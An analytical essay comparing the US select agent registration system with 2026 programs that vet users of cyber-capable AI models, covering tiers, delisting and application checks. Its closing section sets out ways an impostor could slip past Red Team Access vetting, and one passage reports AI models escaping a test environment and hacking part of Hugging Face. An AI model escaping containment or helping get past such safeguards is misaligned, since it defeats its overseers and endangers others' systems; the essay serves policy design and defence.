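# What Select Agent Registration Can Teach Programs That Vet Users of Cyber-Capable AI Models

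## The two systems being compared

Select agents are pathogens and toxins that the US government lists because they could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. The list includes the organisms that cause anthrax, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease, a bacterium that wilts crops, and the toxin ricin. Since 2003, laboratories in the United States have had to register with the Federal Select Agent Program before they may hold, use or ship a select agent, and their staff have had to pass a federal records check before handling one. In 2026 several AI companies set up a superficially similar system. Their newest models are so good at breaking into software that the companies block most requests for such help from the public, but they lift some of those blocks for security professionals they have vetted.

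Both systems try to let people with a good reason do dangerous work while keeping everyone else away from it. The laboratory system has run for more than twenty years and the AI programs for less than one, so the older system is a natural place to look for rules worth copying. How well those rules would transfer depends on how similar pathogens and models are, and in some respects they are very different.

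### How the laboratory rules grew

Two agencies run the Federal Select Agent Program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) regulates the agents that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) regulates those that threaten animals and plants. Both regulate some agents, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax.

Congress built the system in steps, each after an incident that exposed a gap in the rules. Morse (2015), the CDC official who co-chaired the committee behind the first law, gives a firsthand account of the early history in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* Until the mid-1990s, federal rules restricted dangerous animal and plant pathogens, but no comparable rules covered human pathogens. After an Ohio man obtained plague bacteria by mail order in 1995, the committee drafted a framework, and Congress put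 it into the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of April 1996. The act required the health secretary to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer, while keeping them available for legitimate research and education. From April 1997, anyone who shipped or received a listed agent had to register with the CDC.

That rule covered only transfers. A laboratory that already had anthrax and never sent or received any did not have to register. The gap became apparent during the investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters, when the FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the bacterium. The CDC knew only of those that had transferred it since April 1997, and Morse judges that its list was probably incomplete.

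Congress closed the gap with two statutes. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to possess a biological agent or toxin of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies. It also barred "restricted persons," including people with a serious conviction and people in the country unlawfully, from possessing or shipping select agents. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002 then extended registration from transfer to possession and use. It also gave the government power to inspect laboratories and required a review of the select agent list at least every two years.

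The 2002 act also set up the check on individuals. A registered laboratory decides which of its people have a legitimate need for access and sends their names and fingerprints to the government. The FBI then searches its records for anything that makes them restricted persons, a step called the security risk assessment. In February 2003, almost seven years after the first law, new regulations replaced the 1997 transfer rule with a system that covered possession and people.

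The Federal Select Agent Program is small. At the end of 2024 it had 230 registered entities (organizations certified to possess, use or transfer named agents) and 8,902 people approved to handle them. The CDC was the lead agency for 193 entities and APHIS for 37. Seven organizations joined during the year and three left. According to Morse, the program had over 400 registered facilities and more than 13,171 individuals at the end of 2012, but the counts alone don't show why it shrank.

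The program also reports that since 2003 no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in regulated laboratories, and it knows of no illness among the general public from that work. This record is reassuring, but it is only weak evidence that the rules are responsible for it, because deliberate attacks with these agents were also very rare before 2003.

### What a cyber-capable model can do

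Most software contains mistakes. Some of them are vulnerabilities, which let an intruder crash a machine, read its data or take it over. An exploit is working code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability the software's developers do not yet know about. Finding zero-days and writing exploits for them used to take rare skill and a lot of time.

AI models changed this within about a year. One common test is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a contestant has to break into a practice system. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that the company's models' scores on such challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. By April 2026 Anthropic had used an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's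 *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

*OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber to build working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, including 588 that were previously unknown. The total was more than five times the total in a July study that used the company's GPT-5.6 Sol.

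A defender uses these abilities to find a flaw before anyone else does and get it fixed. The defender often writes an exploit too, because a working attack proves that the flaw is real and shows how far an intruder could get. An attacker also needs to find the flaw and write the exploit. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The wording of the request is the same whether the user is about to patch the code or has no right to be looking at it.

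Automated filters that have little more than the request to go on must therefore block too much or too little, and the companies have chosen to block too much. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the refusals and filters on its public models stop most cyber work. Security professionals lose legitimate work this way, and the loss could be large. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's first access program, helped to uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities. If a filter can't tell a defender from an attacker, the remaining option is to verify who the user is.

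### Vetted access in 2026

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February, a pilot that required identity checks for using its models in riskier security work. Anthropic's first program, Project Glasswing, began on 7 April and was much narrower. It gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic had no plans to release the model to the public.

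Later in April OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions, for users at the highest of several new levels of trusted access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, which seemed to be a comment on Anthropic's short list of partners.

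Anthropic then added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to its own program in June. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) puts the new total at roughly 200. Anthropic explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was hurrying because it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and some might release them without safeguards. On that view, vetted access gives defenders a head start, and slow vetting shortens it.

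Meanwhile, OpenAI repeatedly renamed its cyber offerings. It grouped them under the name Daybreak, at first with three levels, which the trade news site CyberScoop described when the platform opened. On 10 August, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), it moved to the two tiers it still uses. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for authorized attacks on systems to test them.

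The models were becoming more dangerous over the same months. Three days before announcing the two tiers, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of its risk framework. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting zero-days in many well-defended real systems without human help. In September the company confirmed the rating and released GPT-6 Astra, but limited its strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

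Until 6 October, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program offered one level of access, on models below the Mythos class. It now has three tiers that include Mythos models: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Members of Project Glasswing are moving into Specialized Access.

OpenAI followed on 5 November with GPT-6 Cyber, its fourth cyber model of the year. A limited number of Daybreak Red customers get it first, and *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports additional identity and account security requirements and more monitoring. Shao writes that Google's Fairwind Program offers vetted defenders the company's Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

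All of these are company programs run under contracts and terms of use. Congress has passed nothing like the 2002 act for them, so the companies decide who gets access, as the title of Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) suggests.

### Holding a material and using a service

A laboratory physically holds the pathogens it works with, and a small sample of a living agent can grow into a large one. The government relies on the laboratory's reports and on inspections to know about the sample. These facts explain many of the rules. Laboratories need approval before each transfer (the Federal Select Agent Program approved 231 in 2024, 188 of which were completed by the end of the year), and they must report any theft, loss or release immediately. If the government revokes a registration, the vials stay in the building until someone destroys or removes them.

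The AI programs give access to hosted models, which run on servers that belong to the developer or to a cloud company working with the developer. Users send requests to these servers and receive outputs, so the company can record, filter or refuse any request. The problem the FBI ran into in 2001 should not arise here, because a company that hosts its model can list everyone with access at any time.

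It can also cut people off at once. In its guide to the *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An organization that puts too many people on one of the two higher tiers automatically loses access in all its workspaces until it is back under the limit. A government can also suspend all access to a model with an order to one company, which it could not do for a pathogen held by 50 laboratories. In 2026, according to Anthropic's site, the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

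Hosting also lets a company give customers a model's results without giving them direct access to the model. Since August, customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product have been able to use Mythos 5 to search their software for flaws. They receive a list of findings and suggested patches, but cannot use the scan to ask Mythos for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this route carries much less risk because most of the danger comes from direct access.

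The contrast with pathogens is real but easy to overstate. Closing a user's account does not retrieve an exploit the user has already downloaded. Logging has exceptions too, since Anthropic requires data retention, the keeping of prompts and outputs for review, but exempts some organizations. Vetting users also does not prevent a model from doing damage its user never intended. Johnson describes an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked into part of Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI models and code.

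The closest thing to a vial in the AI case is the set of files that make up the model, and here the developer has to guard them. If someone steals those files, or if another developer publishes an open-weight model of similar ability, anyone with enough computing power can run the model without the developer logging its use or being able to shut it off. OpenAI expected capable open-weight models "soon" when it began its program in February. The laboratory rules have a similar weakness, since many select agents occur in nature. Morse notes that scientists have questioned whether the regulations would stop a trained microbiologist from isolating one.

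The two systems also work on different schedules. The government has to review its list of select agents every two years. OpenAI released cyber models in April, June, August and November of a single year, and each release reopened the question of who should have access to which models.

The two systems also differ in scale. In June Anthropic estimated that "hundreds of thousands" of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even 200,000 applicants, the lowest reading of that phrase, would be more than twenty times the number of people approved to handle select agents. The Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals in 2024, including renewals, and at that rate 200,000 would take about 47 years. This comparison is crude because Anthropic's figure mixes organizations with individuals, and the 4,210 reflects how many people applied,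 which may be far below what the FBI could handle. But Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its lowest tier within two days, so any check it borrows from the select agent program would have to fit into that time or apply to far fewer people.

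## Deciding what to restrict and how many tiers to have

How many people a program has to vet depends on what it restricts. The select agent rules start from a list of organisms and toxins. The CDC's final rule in the Federal Register (2024) gives the four criteria that the 2002 act requires the health secretary to consider when drawing up the list: the effect of exposure on human health, how contagious the agent is and how it reaches people, whether effective drugs and vaccines exist, and anything else the secretary considers appropriate, such as the needs of children. In practice, the CDC also considers factors such as how easily someone could produce the agent and how hard the cleanup would be.

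The agriculture secretary applies similar criteria to animal and plant diseases, but must also weigh the effect on research. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024) explains that the 2018 Farm Bill requires the secretary to consider whether listing an agent would seriously set back research on the disease, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of not listing it. The health secretary may consider lost research under "any other criteria," but the statute doesn't require it.

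### Getting on the list

The first list, in 1997, had 42 entries. Morse recalls that his committee took them from an export-control list kept by the Australia Group, an informal group of governments. The committee also considered whether anyone had already turned an agent into a weapon. The list then grew, partly because the 2002 act added diseases that affect only animals or plants.

For the review held every two years, the CDC has relied on experts to rank the agents. In *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*, Pillai, Fruetel and colleagues (2022) tried to make the ranking more systematic. They scored 73 pathogens from 0 to 10 on each of 15 criteria, with 10 the most worrying. They multiplied each score by a weight for that criterion and added the results to get the agent's total. Thirteen experts ranked the criteria by importance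 but could not agree on a full order, so the team sorted them into three groups. In the baseline version, the top group, which included the death rate and the severity of illness, counted three times as much as the bottom one.

The team then plotted how feasible an attack would be against how bad its consequences would be, and treated the area where both were high as the zone for select agents. They also invented four harmless test agents, such as one that doesn't infect humans, and rejected any weighting that put one of them in the zone. The results mostly matched the official list, but this is only modest support for the method, since the CDC also chose the experts who checked the scores. Some pathogens fell close to any threshold the team tried, so even with a careful scoring system, the agency has to decide the borderline cases. The scoring also leaves out the downsides of restricting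 an agent, including the effect on research, which the Farm Bill raises.

### Getting off it

Removing an agent from the list takes far longer than the two-year cycle suggests. In March 2020 the CDC and APHIS asked the public about dropping three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that cause brucellosis, a livestock disease that people can also catch. Of the 335 comments the CDC received, 325 supported removing at least one of the species and two favored keeping them. A government advisory committee reviewed the comments in seven meetings that year. The agencies formally proposed the removal in January 2024, and it took effect on 16 January 2025, nearly five years after they first asked.

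This was a fairly easy case because brucellosis rarely kills people or spreads between them, and antibiotics treat it. The delay mattered because the three Brucella species were the agents that laboratories most often registered with the CDC in 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. APHIS also acknowledged that listing them had effectively ruled out vaccine trials in which infection spreads naturally between animals.

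The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* includes two other removals from the same date, African horse sickness virus and a plant pathogen. One commenter wanted to keep the horse virus because it kills so many of the animals it infects and no vaccine is available in the United States. APHIS replied that deadliness alone doesn't justify listing. The virus needs insects to carry it, so it would make a poor weapon.

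*Brucella* remains regulated after its delisting. The CDC still recommends high-containment laboratories for work with it, and anyone who wants to move it needs a $150 permit from the Department of Agriculture.

A laboratory can also ask for an exclusion, which removes a weakened strain, or a less potent form of a toxin, from regulation while the parent agent stays on the list. The program publishes the exclusions it grants so that other laboratories can use them. It received one new request in 2024, for a strain of African swine fever virus, and denied it. An exclusion covers only the unmodified strain. The Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 SA Grams* (2024) reports that certain modifications made an excluded vaccine strain of Junín virus more virulent, so the modified versions count as select agents.

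### Experiments that need their own approval

A certificate to hold an agent does not cover everything a laboratory might do with it. Three kinds of work, which the regulations call restricted experiments, need separate approval each time:

- giving an agent resistance to a drug when that could make the disease harder to control
- engineering DNA that carries the genes for the most lethal toxins
- creating certain hybrids of the viruses behind SARS and COVID-19

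The approval requirement also covers possession of the products.

The laboratory's Responsible Official, who answers to the government for the laboratory's compliance, submits requests to run restricted experiments. Under the Federal Select Agent Program's *Restricted Experiments Guidance*, an advisory committee of government experts may also review them. In 2024 the program received two requests, both involving botulinum toxin, and approved both. The program can review each request individually only because so few experiments fall under the rule. The figure can't show whether the rule prevents anything, since laboratories may not ask about experiments they expect the program to refuse.

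### How Tier 1 came about

Apart from restricted experiments, the 2005 regulations treated every agent alike, so a laboratory working on *Brucella* faced the same controls as one working on Ebola virus. The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman objected that this made legitimate research on the less dangerous agents difficult. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal panel, raised the same objection and recommended in a 2009 report that the government shorten the list or divide it by risk. Morse also cites the argument, from a National Research Council report, that controls should match an agent's potential as a weapon.

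Executive Order 13546, signed by President Obama in July 2010, adopted the second option. It required the two departments to identify the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the greatest potential for mass casualties or devastating damage to the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. A federal panel picked 13 agents, about a fifth of the list, for Tier 1. Laboratories that hold them need three physical barriers, an intrusion detection system, a known response time for guards and extra checks on staff.

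Tier 1 has turned out to be less exclusive than the executive order implies. In 2024, 119 entities, 52% of the total, were registered for at least one Tier 1 agent and so needed to meet the stricter security requirements for some of their work. The reform spared laboratories that work only on agents outside Tier 1 from those requirements.

Agents also don't seem to leave Tier 1. *Trimming tiers* (Wells, Grisham and Parker, 2025) found only two changes to its membership since 2012, both additions, and no published criteria for moving an agent out of Tier 1 or off the list. Having a treatment doesn't seem to be enough to move an agent out, since treatments are available for 73% of Tier 1 agents, compared with 12.5% of the others. Governments probably funded drugs against the agents they feared most, which would explain part of the difference. Wells and colleagues suspect that an agent's history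 strongly influences its tier, since 80% of Tier 1 agents have been the subject of past weapons efforts, compared with 52% of the rest.

The 2024 review shows that an agent can stay in Tier 1 even when the CDC agrees it does not meet the standard. The agency said in its Federal Register notice that the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin fall short of that standard, and nine of the 14 people who commented supported moving them down. It kept them in Tier 1 because the toxin itself belongs there and it worried that laboratories and inspectors would struggle to apply two sets of rules to experiments that involve both. In the same notice, it moved Nipah virus up to Tier 1 over the objections of nine out of ten commenters. That decision looks sound, since Nipah spreads between people and kills at least 40% of those it infects. Still, in both cases the agency chose the stricter rule against the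 views of most commenters.

### The AI companies' tiers

Anthropic's three tiers differ in the work they allow and in who can apply. In the table below, a red team is a group that attacks an organization's systems, with permission, to test them.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malicious software, checking and ranking vulnerabilities | Organizations, and individuals such as independent researchers and open-source maintainers | No default limit |
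| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, building attack tools, writing exploits | Organizations only, mainly testing firms and in-house red teams | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and research into the most severe techniques | Organizations only, with authority to test such systems | Up to 25 |

Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company for the top tier. Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most operators of critical infrastructure, and it reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. The caps limit how many people within each organization can use the riskier capabilities, but not how many organizations can be approved.

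Some uses are off limits in every tier. Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which make a system unavailable, often by flooding it with traffic), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also bans any request with stated malicious intent, though this rule can't catch people who hide their intent. Approval covers only an organization's own security work unless Anthropic separately approves work for clients.

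OpenAI's two tiers relax safeguards on different sets of models. Daybreak Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the stronger Astra model keeps its standard safeguards for them. Daybreak Red customers also get fewer refusals from Astra and can use GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval, so in effect OpenAI has three levels above ordinary access.

OpenAI's main ban depends on whether the user has permission. The program's rules, which OpenAI published when it used an earlier set of levels, forbid users to compromise a system's security. The ban also covers "dual-use" work, which serves both defenders and attackers, if the user has malicious intent, lacks authorization or exceeds it.

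### Restricting a model, an activity or a user

The laboratory rules restrict materials, activities and people. The AI programs also vet users, but OpenAI mostly gives vetted users access to particular models, while Anthropic mostly allows them particular activities.

Restricting by model is closest to the select agent list, and it is easy to enforce because a company always knows which model it is serving. But a pathogen on the list has few everyday uses, while a leading AI model has thousands, so withholding the model would deprive many people who have no interest in hacking. OpenAI avoids this by keeping Astra available with its safeguards on.

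Tiers named after models also go out of date quickly. In June, OpenAI's levels were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with trusted access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. By November, only existing customers could still use GPT-5.5-Cyber, and OpenAI plans to withdraw it from its API in February 2027. Anthropic's tiers should last longer because they describe kinds of work. All three tiers offer the same models with different safeguards, and Anthropic has added Mythos 5.2 since they opened.

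To restrict an activity, someone has to be able to recognize it. A reviewer can usually tell from a laboratory's protocol whether an experiment would make a bacterium resistant to a drug. But exploit code doesn't show whether the target's owner agreed to the attack, so the companies also vet users. Proof of the owner's permission would help too. Anthropic warns that even approved users will sometimes hit refusals and automated blocks on work their tier allows.

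Anthropic's lowest boundary may also have the botulinum problem. Defense Access covers confirming that a vulnerability is real, and Red Team Access covers writing exploits, but a working exploit is often the best confirmation. The CDC handled its awkward boundary by keeping the less dangerous item under the stricter rules. If Anthropic did the same, it would prevent independent researchers from confirming vulnerabilities, because individuals can't apply for Red Team Access. It would do less harm to let Defense Access users write simple exploits for flaws in their own software and reserve the higher tier for attacks on live systems.

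The AI tiers have no close equivalent of a restricted experiment. Once Anthropic admits an organization to a tier, the organization can run tests without asking again, though in-house red teams must confirm when they apply that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. That seems right for ordinary testing, since the owner knows far more about the system than Anthropic does, and security firms run too many tests for Anthropic to review each one. Approval for each test could work for attacks on power grids or flight systems, which should be much rarer. The teams that run them have at most 25 people, and the government already takes part in admitting them. The caseload would have to stay closer to the select agent program's two requests a year than to thousands.

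### When attackers can get the same thing elsewhere

A restriction does little good if attackers have a substitute, and many select agents can be found in nature. In 2024, laboratories sent the government 1,484 reports of select agents identified in samples from patients, animals and other sources. Those sent to the CDC included 214 reports of the bacterium that causes tularemia and 12 of the plague bacterium, both Tier 1 agents. By Morse's account, Casadevall and Relman accept that the rules make an important contribution to security in the case of smallpox, which no longer circulates, and of agents that are hard to find in the wild. For agents that are easier to isolate, the rules may give a false sense of security.

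New technology is widening the problem. One commenter urged the government to consider regulating genetic material that someone could use to create a select agent. The CDC conceded that synthesizing agents is getting easier, but made no change in response.

This objection is a good reason to put lighter controls on some agents, but a weaker reason to drop controls altogether. Isolating a pathogen takes skill that most would-be attackers lack. The rules also make unregistered possession a crime, so the police can act before anyone uses the agent.

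An open-weight model is a more complete substitute for a restricted model than a soil sample is for a lab's stock of a pathogen, because users can train away the model's refusals and its developer can't recall it. Until a capable open-weight model is released, restrictions on the leading models still deny attackers some capability. How long those restrictions are worth having depends on how long open-weight models take to catch up.

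Open-weight models trail the leading ones by some months. In June 2026, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would match Mythos's cyber ability within six to twelve months. That would be between December 2026 and June 2027, or eight to fourteen months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic made this forecast while explaining why it was in a hurry, and the forecast covers closed models as well as open ones, so open-weight models could take longer. Testing open-weight and restricted models on the same cyber tasks would give a much better estimate of the lag.

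If the forecast is roughly right, a newly restricted model will keep its lead for six to twelve months. Restriction hinders defenders' work for as long as it lasts, but most of the benefit of denying attackers the model's capability disappears once an equivalent open-weight model is available. Speed therefore matters a great deal. Anthropic's two-week target for a Red Team review would use up 4–8% of the lead, which seems tolerable, although the company admits that reviews are running late. A removal process as slow as the one for *Brucella* would last five to ten times as long as the lead.

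Vetting remains useful after a year because each new model starts a new lead. Anthropic, for example, went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in about eight months. It therefore makes sense to keep the program permanently and remove older models from it quickly.

When a company imposes a restriction, it should therefore also decide how that restriction will end. Wells and colleagues propose thresholds that would prompt the government to reconsider an agent's status. They consider the endangered species list a better example because the same published criteria govern both adding and removing a species. For a cyber model, a review could start when an open-weight model matches it on a fixed set of tests, with a deadline of a few weeks. The restriction would then end unless the company could show that its own model still gave attackers a real advantage. The company should also consider the Farm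 Bill's question in that review, substituting harm to defensive work for harm to disease research.

Removing a restriction shouldn't be fully automatic, because the company might have a good case for keeping it. For example, a hosted model saves an attacker the cost of hardware, and two models with equal scores on practice systems may not do equally well against a defended network. Restrictions on the work that Defense Access covers should be removed first, since that work is the least dangerous and probably has the most applicants.

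A company that stopped vetting users could still keep other controls, just as *Brucella* laboratories still have to follow containment standards. It could open an older model's cyber abilities to everyone while continuing to log requests and block those that seek help with extortion or mass destruction. Attackers who used the hosted model would leave a record with the company, which they wouldn't do if they ran an open-weight model on their own machines.

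## Registering organizations before they get access

Once a program has decided what to restrict, it has to find out whether the organizations that apply are what they claim to be. American laboratories have to register because in 1995 a supplier accepted a customer's claims without checking them.

### The forged letterhead

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with training in microbiology and ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, set out to buy plague bacteria. No law prohibited this. The supplier, the American Type Culture Collection, told him he had to run an established laboratory to open an account. According to Morse, Harris faxed back false information on a forged letterhead and gave his home address as the laboratory's. The supplier approved the account, and he ordered three vials by phone.

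*Man Arrested Buying Bacteria Through Mail*, a Spokesman-Review report from that month, adds that Harris was a well and tank inspector for a testing laboratory. The laboratory's spokesman said Harris had used its certification without permission. If so, a supplier that checked only whether the certification was genuine would still have sent him the vials.

The vials took four days to ship, so Harris called the supplier to complain. The staff became suspicious when he described the experiments he had in mind, and they alerted the CDC. The CDC talked to Harris, established that the laboratory was in his home and notified the Ohio health department. Local police then received the warning and found the three vials unopened in his glove compartment. Harris pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and he got 18 months' probation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthrax Case Accusations Against 2 Men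 Dropped*.

The paperwork didn't reveal the problem, and people familiar with laboratory work caught it in a phone call only after the supplier had shipped the plague bacteria.

### Getting a certificate

A laboratory that wants a select agent applies to the CDC or APHIS on Form 1. The laboratory names its Responsible Official, lists the agents it wants and the people who will handle them, and describes the facility, the planned work and the rooms it will use. Unless the applicant is a government body, the FBI runs a records check on the organization as well as on its people.

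Inspectors then visit the site to confirm what the applicant wrote and check that the laboratory complies with the regulations. Harris's house would have failed this inspection, however convincing his letterhead was. The Federal Select Agent Program issues a certificate only after the visit, once the laboratory has met every requirement. The certificate covers only the agents and work it describes.

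Many select agent applicants are easy to identify, which helps with vetting. Universities and colleges make up 36% of registered entities, state and local agencies 29%, federal agencies 13%, and commercial companies only 17%. The AI programs also have to vet young private firms and people working alone, who can invent a reputation much more easily and whose existence is harder to confirm.

### The queue in 2024

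The program had 15 applications for new registrations under review in 2024. Only three of them had arrived that year.

| Year received | Under review in 2024 | Approved | Withdrawn | Pending at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2022 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2023 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2024 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

The application from 2019 that succeeded took at least four years. At the other extreme, one laboratory applied and got its approval within 2024.

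The program gives no reason for any of the delays. An applicant might have been slow to finish a building or fix a problem, or the program might have been slow to review the file. The figures also make the process look slower than it usually is, because they leave out applications from 2019, 2022 and 2023 that went through quickly, before 2024 began. A fair estimate of the typical wait would need the dates for every application received in a given year.

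Even so, an organization can evidently wait years for a certificate. That delay is a serious nuisance for a vaccine laboratory, but it would amount to a refusal for a security team, because a restricted model may stay ahead of open-weight models for only six to twelve months.

### Renewals, amendments and shipments

A registration typically lasts no more than three years, and renewing it involves another full inspection. The program approved 21 renewals in 2024. If 230 entities renewed at an even rate over three years, there would be about 77 renewals a year, so renewals are probably concentrated in other years.

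A laboratory needs approval for most significant changes it makes between renewals. The program approved 960 amendments in 2024, or about four per entity. Of these, 794 added, changed or removed a description of the work, 47 modified a room or suite, and 46 replaced the Responsible Official. The total excludes administrative changes that the program's online system handles automatically, such as removing a person from a registration.

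Shipments also need approval, and the recipient must be registered for the agent, which closes the gap that Harris used. The supplier no longer has to judge a buyer by its letterhead, because the government has already inspected the buyer's laboratory.

The sender doesn't have to be registered. Of the 231 transfers approved in 2024, 75 were from unregistered organizations to registered ones. Imports accounted for 53 of these, and the other 22 followed the discovery of an agent in a diagnostic sample. This makes sense because the rule is meant to control where agents end up, and a hospital that finds anthrax in a patient's blood should have an easy way to hand it over.

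Of these controls, the AI companies should copy renewal but not the requirement to approve every amendment. Anthropic's guide to its Cyber Verification Program sets no expiry date for approvals, although the company can review them at any time. Annual renewal would be reasonable for the two higher tiers, because some of the evidence Anthropic accepts must already come from the last 12 months.

Reviewing every change in an organization's work would overwhelm the company. At the laboratories' rate, 10,000 approved organizations would generate about 42,000 reviews a year, mostly of changes that pose no new danger. Anthropic lets administrators add people up to their tier's limit without reapplying, but on the higher tiers they may add only members of the team named in the application. It would be worth also requiring organizations to report a new team leader or owner, since either change can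 make an organization less trustworthy.

### What the AI companies ask for

Every organization that applies to Anthropic's program gives its legal name, address and business registration number, and the person applying has to prove their identity. That person must be an owner or administrator of the organization's Anthropic account and should use a company email address if there is one. For Defense Access, the organization then only has to describe its security work, accept the terms and attest to two security controls.

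Red Team Access requires evidence that the applicant really does this kind of work, and what counts as evidence depends on who is applying.

| Applicant | Evidence |
|---|---|
| In-house red team | Proof of a company security program, such as a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year; the team's name, leader and rough size; and certified testers, public work such as conference talks, or a redacted test report |
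| Testing firm | One of the following: a recognized testing accreditation, full membership of FIRST (an association of incident response teams), authority to assign entries in CVE (a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), or a recent CVE credit |
| Smaller firm with none of those | Business registration at least a year old; public information about its services; two certified testers; and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the last 12 months |

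Operators of critical infrastructure that apply as an in-house team must also show that they are listed in a registry for their sector. An organization applying for Specialized Access must explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. This requirement has no equivalent on Form 1, and it is a good way to keep the top tier small.

OpenAI published much less about its criteria. As of June 2026, it might ask applicants about their organization, security abilities and planned work, and for "verification or trust information". It also weighed whether the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, and warned that buying a contract would not guarantee access to its specialized cyber model. This leaves OpenAI more room for judgment, but an honest small firm would find it hard to predict the result or prepare for it.

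Anthropic's targets of two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access are far shorter than the waits laboratories face, though it sets no target for Specialized Access. The comparison favors the AI programs, because a software team has no containment laboratory to inspect. Anthropic also lets an organization that applies for a higher tier use a lower one it qualifies for while it waits. A defender can then start analyzing malicious software in the first week, even if permission to write exploits comes a month later.

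### Whether a modern Harris would pass

Someone like Harris could probably get Defense Access without inventing a laboratory, because individuals can apply in their own names with a government ID and a description of their security work. Anthropic would at least know who he was, which the plague supplier didn't, and he would not get permission to develop exploits.

Red Team Access would be harder to get with a forged letterhead. Anthropic tells applicants to link to sources it can check for itself, such as a public registry or the body that issued a certificate, and warns that a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. This is the right lesson to draw from 1995, because someone who can forge a letterhead can't easily add his firm to an accreditation body's list.

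The route for smaller firms is the weakest. Registering a company is easy in many places, and the registration is old enough after a year. Anthropic accepts the firm's own website as information about its testing services. A redacted contract or test report is close to Harris's letterhead, since the applicant supplies it and has blacked out the details a reviewer would want to check. The main obstacle is therefore the requirement for two certified testers. The issuer can confirm that their certificates are real, but not that the testers work for the firm or even know it exists.

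A CVE credit is also becoming weaker evidence. It used to show that a firm had skilled people, but AI models have now found thousands of vulnerabilities. A new firm might use Defense Access to find a flaw, report it properly, and cite the credit as proof that the firm deserves Red Team Access. It would still have to pass business verification, and reporting the flaw would do some good, but the credit would show little about the firm's intentions.

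Harris's alleged use of his employer's certification suggests another route, which may be the most worrying. An employee of a large company could open a new Anthropic account with his work email and apply on behalf of the company's red team, even though he does not belong to it. Much of his evidence could be genuine and public: the cybersecurity section of the annual report, the team leader's name, and the team's conference talks. That evidence would show that the company has a red team, but not that he speaks for it.

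Several other requirements rely on the applicant's word. For Red Team Access, an organization must attest that it runs background checks, controls the devices its staff use, limits outbound network traffic and uses a login method that resists phishing. An in-house team must also promise that its tests are authorized. A laboratory makes similar promises on Form 1, but inspectors visit it before it receives any select agents.

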